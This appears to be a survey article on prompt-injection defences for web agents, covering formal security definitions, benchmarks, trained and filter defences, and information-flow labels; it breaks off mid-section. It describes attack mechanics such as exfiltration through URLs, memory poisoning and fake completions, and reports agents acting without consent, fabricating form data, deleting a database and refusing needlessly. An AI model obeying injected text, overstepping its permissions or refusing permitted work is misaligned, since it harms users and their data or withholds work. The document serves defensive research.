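# Guarantees and usefulness in security policies for autonomous web agents

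## What a security policy for a web agent does and what it can guarantee

A web agent is a language model that carries out a task for a user, step by step, by operating a browser or calling software tools. People use these agents to answer email, pay bills, book hotels and maintain code. The agent acts with its user's accounts and permissions, so a wrong step can move money or disclose private data. But much of the text that influences its actions comes from strangers, such as people who send emails, review hotels or comment on code. A security policy is a rule that determines whether an action the agent proposes is allowed, blocked or held until the user answers. Some policies come with a proof that a particular bad event cannot happen. These policies also tend to block legitimate work, and much of the research is about whether the proof is worth that loss.

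### From reading to acting

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the agent's work into a loop of six steps. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background material from a database, and it may reason about what to do. The model then writes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values, or arguments, to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call. The result goes back into the model's context, the running text it uses to work out the next call, and the loop starts again. For an agent in a browser, the call might be a click and the result the page that opens.

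Prompt injection is text that someone plants in content an agent reads, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a minimal example. Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent has looked up her account number and can load web pages. The email comes from an attacker and tells the agent to load a page on the attacker's server, with the account number in the address. If the model follows this instruction, the attacker gets the number, although Alice's request did not require loading a page. Other injections add no new action. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence under test, also counts cases where the agent makes a call the user wanted, such as a payment, with a value the attacker chose.

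The model cannot reliably tell the two kinds of text apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from companies and universities, contrasts this with databases, where programmers can pass a customer's input separately from the command that uses it. A language model receives everything as one stream of tokens, including any markers that show where the data begins, and persistent attackers have got past such markers.

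Even an agent that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be misled by the data. Suppose the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, and only that file gives the payee and the amount. To pay the bill, the agent has to take the payee's account from a document a stranger may have written. According to *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence that checks where values come from, the unresolved difficulty is that the information the agent needs arrives by the same route as the attack, and the content alone cannot show whether it is trustworthy.

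### What a policy decides

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a third-party program. The policy therefore belongs in a reference monitor, separate software that must approve every action before it takes effect. The monitor needs the proposed action, its arguments and the source of the data in them, which designers often attach to the data as a label. For the same 50-euro transfer, a policy might allow the payment if the recipient's account number came from the user's own request, ask the user if the number came from a file the user named, and block the payment if the number came from an unknown sender's email.

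A policy can also depend on earlier events. In Dongol's formal model, a monitor has a starting state, a function that allows or denies each request, and a function that updates the state after events such as reading an email. Such a monitor can protect Alice by withdrawing the page-loading tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The injected call then fails even if the model attempts it. Alice still gets her summary, because summarising does not require the tool. But a task that had to send a reply after reading the email would fail if the monitor withdrew the sending tool in the same way.

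A deterministic defence is enforced by ordinary code, so the same inputs always give the same verdict, whatever the model attempts because of text it has read. ROPE's final check is an example. For each sensitive parameter p of a tool f that changes something in the world, the proposed value v must satisfy v ∈ Adm(π(f, p)), where π(f, p) is the rule in force for that parameter during this task, and Adm(π(f, p)) is the set of values the rule admits, given the trusted text the agent has read so far. A language model helps to choose the rules beforehand, reading only the user's request and other trusted material, but it takes no part in the check.

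A heuristic defence, such as a classifier for suspicious text or training to ignore embedded orders, depends on a model's judgement and therefore works only with some probability. Dongol shows why one such defence, which marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it, cannot be proved to work. For any marking that gives different texts different marked versions, and any model that would obey the raw text, there is another possible model that obeys the marked text exactly as the first obeys the raw text. The defence holds if the model does not obey marked text, but the formal model cannot establish that a real model behaves this way.

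### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee is a proof that a named bad event cannot happen, provided stated assumptions hold. For ROPE, Ma and colleagues define the event narrowly, as a value whose only origin is text an attacker could write reaching a parameter that the policy guards by origin. They assume that the attacker cannot alter the user's request or forge an authenticated sender, that the tools and their descriptions are honest, and that the software labels each value's origin correctly. The guarantee does not cover cases where the agent reads a false claim on a page and repeats it to the user, because no tool call causes the harm.

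A monitor can also flawlessly enforce a policy that doesn't match what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists checking policies against users' intentions as an open research problem.

Dongol's theorems rest on seven assumptions about the software that runs the agent, and several are hard for an agent on the open web to meet. The model must reach its tools and all untrusted content only through the monitor, which rules out a browser the monitor does not control. Refusals must have no effect an attacker can see. Outsiders must not be able to write to any source the system treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations does not qualify. A fresh session must clear everything the model retained from untrusted content.

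A published attack on ChatGPT's macOS app shows what happens when the last of these fails. A document or web page planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server through image URLs. Dongol modelled the case with a monitor that withdraws the image tool after a web page arrives and restores it at each new session. The user's data still leaks because the memory carries the instruction into the new session and the monitor treats the memory as safe. Once the monitor treats the memory as untrusted, the security theorem applies again.

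### How the verdict depends on the definition

Even with the assumptions settled, which agents count as secure depends on the definition of "secure". In 2026, researchers began writing such definitions for agents using proof assistants, programs that mechanically check every step of a proof.

The classical definition is noninterference, which requires that any two runs differing only in the user's secrets look the same to the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a programming language for agents with a noninterference theorem checked in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem covers the interpreter that calls the model, so it applies to every agent written in the language. Programmers can also relax the rule for secrecy without weakening the rule for integrity (whether untrusted data can influence what the agent does), or vice versa.

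Dongol argues that plain noninterference is too strict for useful agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests by sending its user's calendar violates it, because the assistant's replies are meant to depend on the user's data. Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Act(r) is what the attacker feeds into a run r, and Obs(r) is what the attacker sees of it. Two runs with different secrets leak if Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂). The agent is relatively secure if, for every such leak, the reference agent can leak the same pair of secrets, possibly in response to a different message from the attacker.

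Dongol compares the definitions on small test agents. The first follows an injected instruction to send the calendar, though the email is not a genuine meeting request. The second also sends a password-reset code. The third sends a 0 or a 1 depending on an answer based on private notes, so its choice reveals information about the notes even though neither digit is secret.

| Definition | Calendar | Reset code | 0 or 1 |
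|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference: nothing about the secrets may show | fails | fails | fails |
| Delimited release: a written policy lists what may go out | passes if the policy lists the calendar | fails under the task's policy | fails under the task's policy |
| Explicit secrecy: only direct copying of secrets counts | fails | fails | passes |
| Relative security: only what injection adds counts | passes | fails | fails |

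The calendar column is the contentious one because the agent passes under relative security even though it obeyed a stranger's instruction. It passes because the stranger could have had the calendar by asking properly. Someone who wants agents to take orders only from their users would call that a failure. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) is closer to this view. It divides security into four properties and counts a violation when any one fails. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) illustrates three of them. An agent that treats an email's text as a command breaks source authorisation. An agent that starts sending replies when it was only supposed to summarise the mail has lost task alignment. A coding agent that deletes a production database to free storage is still pursuing its task, but the task does not authorise that action. The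 weakness of this approach is that the formal version relies on ideal oracles to check the properties, for instance to determine whether the agent has drifted from its objective. Real systems have to approximate these oracles, sometimes with another language model.

Relative security also has a loophole, which Dongol describes. Suppose an agent is designed to accept one guess at a secret and reply whether it was right, but an injection makes it send the entire secret. The agent still passes, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have told them apart. A stricter variant, in which the reference agent's input may not depend on the secret, catches this. Whether an agent counts as secure can also depend on what the attacker can observe. If Alice must approve the exact text of every reply, the agent is secure against someone who sees only the messages and their order, but it can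 leak information to someone who also times them.

The larger limitation for web agents is scope. Relative security needs a plan that exists before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol excludes agents whose model picks calls one at a time, because they have no such plan and so there is no reference to compare them with. The theory also covers only leaks, so it leaves out an agent that acts wrongly without disclosing anything. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) addresses integrity and provides machine-checked attacks and fixes for its language-model cases.

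### What a monitor can enforce

Noninterference compares two runs, but a monitor observes only one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a mechanism evaluates each run by itself, so the policy must be a test that a single run passes or fails. The mechanism also cannot predict later steps. It has to stop a run that breaks the policy even if a later step would have fixed the problem, so no continuation of a forbidden beginning can be acceptable. Finally, any rejection has to come after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. Schneider shows that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties.

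His example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it refuses every send in the second. The protection for Alice has the same form, with an untrusted email in place of the file. A monitor that can also insert its own actions, or block one action and let the program continue, can enforce somewhat more than safety properties.

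The result also helps explain why firm rules can block harmless behavior. A monitor meant to prevent information leaks actually enforces a stricter safety property, which implies that there are none. That property may forbid runs in which nothing would have leaked, such as one where a program reads a harmless file and then sends an unrelated message.

Availability, in the sense that no user waits forever, is not a safety property unless the policy sets a deadline. However long a user has waited, access might still come at the next step, so the monitor can never declare a violation. "The agent completes the task" has the same structure. Adding prohibitions to a policy never breaks a safety property, since forbidding more runs never introduces a bad event. Schneider notes the limit case, a policy that permits no runs. An agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Under relative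 security, taking away a tool can turn a pass into a fail, because the reference agent loses a disclosure that used to match the injected one. But a monitor that denies every call still passes this test, and Dongol concludes that task completion needs a separate check.

### Measuring usefulness

How much a policy reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how much the user's request leaves open. In the AutoDojo study, Ma and colleagues sort requests into three kinds. A fully specified request names the action and all its values, as when a user gives a new postal address and asks the agent to update the account. A parameter-open request names the action but leaves a value for the agent to look up, as in "pay the bill in this file". An action-open request leaves even the action to outside content, as in "do what this email asks" or "do everything on my to-do list". The last two kinds, called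 data-dependent tasks, are what people typically want from an agent.

The same openness also helps attackers. With no defence and the benchmark's standard attack, GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's goal in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the rates were 83.3%, 54.6% and 36.2%. When a user lets a document decide which actions to take, an injection can pass as another item on the list and doesn't need to look like an order. Two defences that derive the permitted tools from the user's request, Progent and DRIFT, kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind. On many action-open requests, however, they permitted only tools that read, which stops the attacker but also prevents the agent from completing the user's task whenever the list includes a payment or a message.

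Researchers report two main numbers. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes, measured with and without an attack present. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The two must be read together, because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. An attack success rate also depends on the attack and the model tested. In the AutoDojo tests on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a classifier that filters out injections, let through none of the standard attacks but 28.0% of the attacks that adapted to it. On Claude-Haiku-4.5, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence installed, so any defence would have appeared effective.

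Most of the results on tool-calling agents come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates workspace, Slack, travel and banking environments, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing tasks with goals inside each environment gives 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the current version as having over 900. After each run, ordinary code checks the environment to see whether, for example, money was transferred. The benchmark doesn't use a language model as judge because a successful injection might fool the judge as well. Its strictest utility measure counts a case only if the agent solves the user's task and causes none of the attacker's side effects.

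The benchmark's main weakness is its choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that AgentDojo and similar tests focus on requests that are fully specified in the prompt, which makes defences that shut out context look better than they are. AgentDyn, a later extension, makes a related criticism.

The usual test for agents in a browser is *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which runs on working copies of GitLab, a code-sharing site, and the forum Reddit. The attacker can write issues, posts and comments but cannot change the rest of the page, and has 21 goals, such as deleting the user's project or adding an outsider as its owner. Agents built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o1 began to follow the injected instruction in 16 to 86% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 0 to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the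 agents' lack of skill at long tasks. Newer models are far more capable, so these rates are a poor guide to the current danger.

WASP has other gaps. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can complete one of its user tasks, posting a fixed comment on an issue, without reading the description that contains the injection. A defence can therefore hide the description without preventing the agent from completing the task. *ceLLMate* (2025), which describes a sandbox for browser agents, argues that WASP's fixed attacks are now too weak to test a defence properly. Its experiments replaced them with scripts that carry out the attacker's goals directly, as if the attacker had already taken over the agent. This is a fair test of a deterministic policy, because the policy's decision should not depend on how the attacker manipulated the model.

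## Trained models, filters and written instructions

Heuristic defences are meant to keep the model from attempting the attacker's goal, so a script that carries out that goal directly cannot test them. The four main methods are to mark untrusted text, train the model to ignore instructions in it, screen it with a classifier, or write rules into the prompt. All four leave the agent with its tools. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that determined attackers defeated twelve published heuristic defences by adapting to each one.

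### Marking untrusted text

Marking labels text that the software knows to be untrusted, such as the body of a web page, with its source. In the simplest version, the developer puts delimiters around the text and tells the model that everything between them is data. A more robust version uses the model's own message format. Chat models receive their input as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user". *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a format with an extra role, "input", for untrusted data. A software library joins the messages into one string and, if it is well written, prevents text from breaking out of its message or changing the message's role.

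Even when the marking is deterministic, the model's response to it is not. An attacker who cannot forge the real marker can still write an imitation, or a fake completion, which is text that makes it look as if the model has finished its answer and received a new request. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such wording by planting questions in documents and giving the documents to 48 configurations, each a combination of a model, a reasoning setting and sometimes a defence. The models answered 12.0% of the planted questions when these stood alone and 37.0% when they followed a fake completion, the highest rate for any framing.

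Marking also requires knowing which text is untrusted. Chen and colleagues assume the agent always gets this information, and they leave out cases where it would have to work out from context whom to trust.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

A developer can train the model to respect the marks. To train Meta-SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues call the best-defended model before theirs, researchers start with an ordinary dataset in which each example pairs an instruction with some data. They plant an instruction from another example in the data. The undefended model then writes a good answer that follows the user, using the clean example, and a bad answer that follows the planted instruction, using that instruction alone.

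Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one while keeping the model close to a reference model. The loss to be minimised is

−log σ( β log [π(g | x_inj) / π₀(g | x)] − β log [π(b | x_inj) / π₀(b | x)] )

Here g and b are the good and bad answers, π is the model in training, π₀ is the undefended model, and x_inj is the input containing the injection. σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps π close to the reference model. In DPO, x is also x_inj.

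Chen and colleagues argue that this choice of x limits the defence. The undefended model often obeys injections, so keeping close to its behaviour on injected inputs preserves some of that obedience. Their loss, SecPO, changes only x, to x_clean, the same input without the injection. They reason from a hypothetical ideal model that answers an injected input exactly as it answers the clean one, and answers clean inputs exactly as the undefended model does. The ideal model's answers to x_inj therefore have the same distribution as the undefended model's answers to x_clean, which the trainers can compute. SecPO also gives more weight to the examples where the injection had swayed the undefended model most. In training runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the log-probability of the bad answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

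The second change is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on attacks designed to beat its current version. For each example, one language model proposes eight injections, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores how close each response came to the attacker's goal. The best injection goes into the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the trainers use the strongest injection found. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and colleagues then reused the injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without searching for new ones.

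They tested both models with attacks not used in training. The figures below are attack success rates in percent. In the first three rows, a case counts as a success if any of up to 800 attempts worked.

| Test | Model | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 80 cases | Qwen3.6-27B | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| SEP, short tasks without tools | Qwen3.6-27B | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
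| SEP, short tasks without tools | Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 89.1 | 12.3 |
| DTaP, 1,838 agent cases, fixed attacks | Qwen3.6-27B | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

Adversarial training and the new loss both contributed to this large improvement. On SEP, adversarial training with the old loss cut the Llama model's rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss cut it further to 12.3%. The new loss mattered more for Qwen, which trained on second-hand injections. Adversarial training with the old loss cut Qwen's rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss cut it to 13.3%.

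The AgentDojo figure is based on only seven successful attacks in 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be half or twice as high. Those runs also used a small extra defence that repeats the user's request in the prompt. The benchmark's fixed attack never succeeded against the same model, which shows that resisting a fixed attack is weak evidence of security.

The training barely changed the model's usefulness. After training, Qwen3.6-27B completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack, compared with 89.7% before, and its average over six tests of instruction-following, science and mathematics rose from 88.9% to 89.1%. On AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks require the agent to change course because of what it reads, the model completed 71.7% both before and after training. One task it completed was to look up the rating of some shoes and buy a better pair if the rating was too low.

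An instruction-tuned model can learn to use data without obeying it, at least when the user has said what to do with the data. Chen and colleagues trained the model to disregard injected content. They regard a harder goal as still open, which is to follow an instruction in untrusted data only when it is consistent with the user's request. An agent needs to do this when a user asks it to work through a to-do list.

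The attacks that still worked mostly presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not notice the attack. Training raised the mean cost of a successful AgentDojo attack from $5.92 to $34.90. The higher cost is an obstacle to mass attacks, but it is a small expense for someone trying to redirect a large payment. Chen and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode in training and in the main tests, although many deployed agents run with reasoning on.

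Training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. The researchers retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on successful attacks from two automated tools, 7,132 from PISmith and 4,282 from RL-Hammer. Unfamiliar attacks then succeeded against the PISmith-trained agent in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and against the RL-Hammer-trained agent in up to 11. The tasks were known weak spots and the sample is small, but the larger collection also produced worse results in three of the study's four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to attack tools finding a trick that works and then repeatedly rewording it.

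They also warn that agents hardened by standard methods can learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, which stops the user's task along with the attack. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries broke at most 10% of the 40 weak spots on the three models tested this way. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks without attacks, compared with 61.86% for the original.

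### Screening content with a classifier

A classifier takes a piece of text and returns a verdict or a score for how closely it resembles an injection. Software then blocks the text, removes the suspicious part or lets the text through unchanged. This approach is attractive because the agent's own model does not need to change.

Classifiers can miss injections and can also block harmless text. Attackers can reword an injection until it passes, as they did with PIGuard in the AutoDojo tests. Blocking harmless text, known as over-defence, is hard to avoid because most classifiers do not know the user's task. Hermon and colleagues note that the same string may be malicious in one application and harmless in another. An instruction to install a package, for example, is suspicious in a hotel review but routine in a software manual. Even correctly detecting an injection can spoil the task. Zorz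 gives the example of PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards the whole email, which may include information the user wanted.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, from text filters to monitors that check actions, and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. The filters were efficient but gave no robust protection against sophisticated injections. Some defences that enforce limits on actions used up to three times as much computation as the baseline, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

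Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a function D that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Let f(x) be a score for how badly the model behaves on prompt x, and let τ be the threshold for unsafe behaviour. They define three properties:

- D is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites.
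- D preserves utility if D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ, so that safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- D is complete if f(D(x)) < τ for every x, so that no output is unsafe.

The theorem states that no wrapper has all three properties. It assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected (roughly, in one piece) and Hausdorff (any two different prompts have neighbourhoods that do not overlap).

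The proof is short. The wrapper D leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves unchanged any prompt that safe prompts come arbitrarily close to. In a connected space, at least one such prompt z lies just outside the safe region, with f(z) = τ. D passes z through, so it is not complete. Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in Lean.

The result is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Why Prompt Injection Defense Wrappers Fail?", suggests. The prompt that gets through sits exactly on the threshold and need not be a serious attack. The proof that a whole region stays unsafe also assumes that f rises faster near z than the wrapper can bring it down. Continuity is also an idealisation, because real prompts are strings of discrete symbols. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a complete defence must lose information by mapping different prompts to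 the same rewrite, as a filter that deletes injections does on purpose.

Bhatt and colleagues say the theorem does not cover training the model, changing its architecture, hard blocklists and classifiers with yes-or-no verdicts, output filters, combinations of defences, human review, adaptive thresholds, or systems that may reject a prompt or send it elsewhere. SecPO therefore falls outside the theorem. The twelve broken defences are better evidence against heuristic defences than the trilemma is.

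### Rules written into the prompt

The easiest policy to write is a paragraph of instructions. The developer or the user's employer states the rules in plain language, and the model processes them along with the rest of its input. The agent may break these rules, and no separate program blocks a violation. Compliance depends on the model recognizing that a rule applies, still applying it many steps later, and giving it priority over other text in its context.

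*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 375 tasks, with 3,057 policies in total, in three business applications: GitLab, the back office of an online shop, and SuiteCRM, which manages customer records. One kind of policy requires the agent to ask the user before deleting a record, and another requires it to keep new code repositories private even if the user wants them public. The test software added the active policies to everything the agent observed, so the agent never had to recall them from the start of the task. Ordinary code then checked the agent's steps for violations.

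The main measure is completion under policy, the share of tasks that an agent finishes without breaking any rules. On average, three agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% under policy. They therefore broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they finished.

| Agent | Completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% |
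| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% |

WebVoyager appears to follow policies best in relative terms, which Levy and colleagues attribute to its seldom getting far enough in a task for a policy to apply. Most violations involved acting without the user's consent or doing things nobody had asked for, such as making up data for a form. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% for tasks with one active policy to 7.1% for those with five or more, while completion regardless of policy hardly changed.

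All three agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and newer ones follow written rules far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the same kind of policy. The company placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. A written confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval, cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. Astra's unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

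The written policy therefore helped the weaker model a great deal and the stronger one only a little, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. These tests mostly cover an agent's own mistakes. Attacks are a harder case, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead of the policy.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Commercial agents combine several of these methods, and their developers publish test results in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that GPT-Red learned through self-play. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 96.23% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, withstood 99.79%. The security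 firm Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks across coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of cases with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

On a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. In browser tests of Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, shows that model matching or outperforming Opus 5 on every injection test reported. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) dates from November.

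Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Astra's 0.21% per attempt, 800 attempts would succeed about 81% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If those attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99.9% in fewer than 40. In some scenarios, the attacks evidently failed however often they were tried.

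The setting matters as much as the number of attempts, so results from coding tests are of almost no use for judging a web agent. In a constrained coding environment, the same Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards, but about 31% of the time in the browser before safeguards.

Safeguards around a model can stop attacks that the model alone would miss. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment, and 8.0% of attacks worked against Claude Opus 4.5 alone. An older set of safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, and an improved set to 1.4%.

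Progress has not been entirely steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised the card for reporting this inconspicuously under a reassuring headline. Anthropic later said the next version, Mythos 5.1, was its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

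The zero in 129 browser scenarios is impressive, but it is compatible with a true rate of around 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, which they are not. It also doesn't show how much the model's caution reduces its usefulness. Chen and colleagues ran Opus 5 on AgentDyn's ordinary tasks and measured a utility of 70.0%, compared with 71.7% for Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model with no defenses, and 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They examined the runs and found that needless refusals accounted for much of the gap.

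### What a model loses by ignoring text

Refusals show up in a utility score, but Hermon and colleagues study a loss that is easier to miss. A model can avoid obeying a planted instruction by treating it as data or by acting as if it were not there, and the attack success rate is the same either way. If the task is to translate or edit the document, though, skipping the instruction is an error because it is part of the text.

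Their benchmark, SecFid, has 1,168 examples, built so that the output shows whether the model obeyed the planted text, treated it as data or ignored it. Suppose the task is to list every university in a document, and the planted text is a question about another university. If the model obeys the planted text, it answers the question. If it treats the text as data, it adds the university to the list. If it ignores the text, it leaves the university out. The other tasks are counting, translation and editing. Security is the share of examples in which the model did not obey the planted text, and fidelity is the share in which the model did not ignore it.

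| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Meta-SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |

None of the 48 configurations scored high on both security and fidelity. Larger models in a family were not reliably better on both measures. Raising reasoning to the highest setting improved security by 12.6 points on average and left fidelity almost unchanged.

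Defences with similar security can differ in how they handle planted text. Hermon and colleagues examined how defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B responded to examples in which the plain model had obeyed the planted text. Meta-SecAlign processed the text faithfully in 54.0% of these examples and ignored it in 36.6%. DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the input, processed it faithfully in 26.8% and ignored it in 60.3%.

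The figures in the security column overstate security because the planted texts were fixed in advance. Meta-SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B scores 99.3% in that column, but the same training method on the same base model failed in 89.1% of cases in Chen and colleagues' adaptive test.

There is also reason to doubt that the trade-off is inevitable. Hermon and colleagues further trained the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer processing planted text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing, a task left out of the extra training, the share of planted texts the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the share it obeyed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. In a smaller test with 252 tool-using scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash had 100% security and 72.6% fidelity, while undefended Llama 3.3 70B scored lower on both, with 72.2% and 44.0%. Every agent in this test lost a good deal of content,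 including those that obeyed none of the planted text. The test shows this more clearly than it shows the trade-off that Hermon and colleagues see in it.

For text that remains ambiguous, the paper offers a rule based on the cost of each error. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of a hijack and C_fid the cost of dropping a harmless passage. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of αC_sec, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − α)C_fid. Dropping is better when

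α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

If a hijack does 99 times as much harm as losing a legitimate sentence, as it might for an agent that can make payments, the system should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If losing a legitimate sentence does nine times as much harm as a hijack, as it might for a translator with no tools, the system should drop only text with more than a 90% chance of being an attack. Even with a better model, the threshold has to be chosen for each deployment, because the relative harm of the two errors depends on how the system is used.

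The rule is sound within its limits, but α is hard to know when attackers choose their words to make α look small. Both choices also have serious drawbacks for an agent that pays bills from emailed invoices, since it cannot work without the text and must not obey it. Hermon and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have a third option besides the two in the rule, which is to keep the passage but remove its authority to direct the agent.

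## Labels that follow untrusted and private data

Information-flow control lets an agent use a suspicious passage without allowing instructions in it to control the agent's actions. Each piece of data has a label recording whether it is trusted and who may read it. The labels follow the data from step to step, and each action is allowed only if it passes a deterministic check of the labels. This relies on someone labeling the data correctly at the start, which is the hard part on the open web.

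### Denning's lattice

The idea is fifty years old. Most access controls of the time decided who could open a file but did not follow the contents afterwards, so a program with access to a secret could pass it on. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every file, variable and user a security class and defined which flows between classes are allowed. A → B means that information in class A may move into class B. Any two classes also have a join, written here as A ⊔ B, which is the class of anything computed from both. It is the lowest class that both may flow into:

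- A → A ⊔ B and B → A ⊔ B.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊔ B → C.

Denning argued that these rules follow from what information flow means. For instance, it would make no sense to let a program store a + b in c but forbid it to store a alone, because the program could set b to zero. In this model, any sequence of secure operations is also secure, so a monitor can check one step at a time.

Data can also leak without being copied. Suppose a program sets b to 0 only when a is 0. Anyone who knows that b started at some other value can read b afterwards and learn whether a was 0, even if the program left b unchanged. Denning called this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow of copying a value.

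### Two rules for agents

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied the model to agents that call tools. Their labels have two parts. The first is trust, where a single bad input is enough: trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. The second is the set of people who may read the data, and here the join is the overlap of the two sets:

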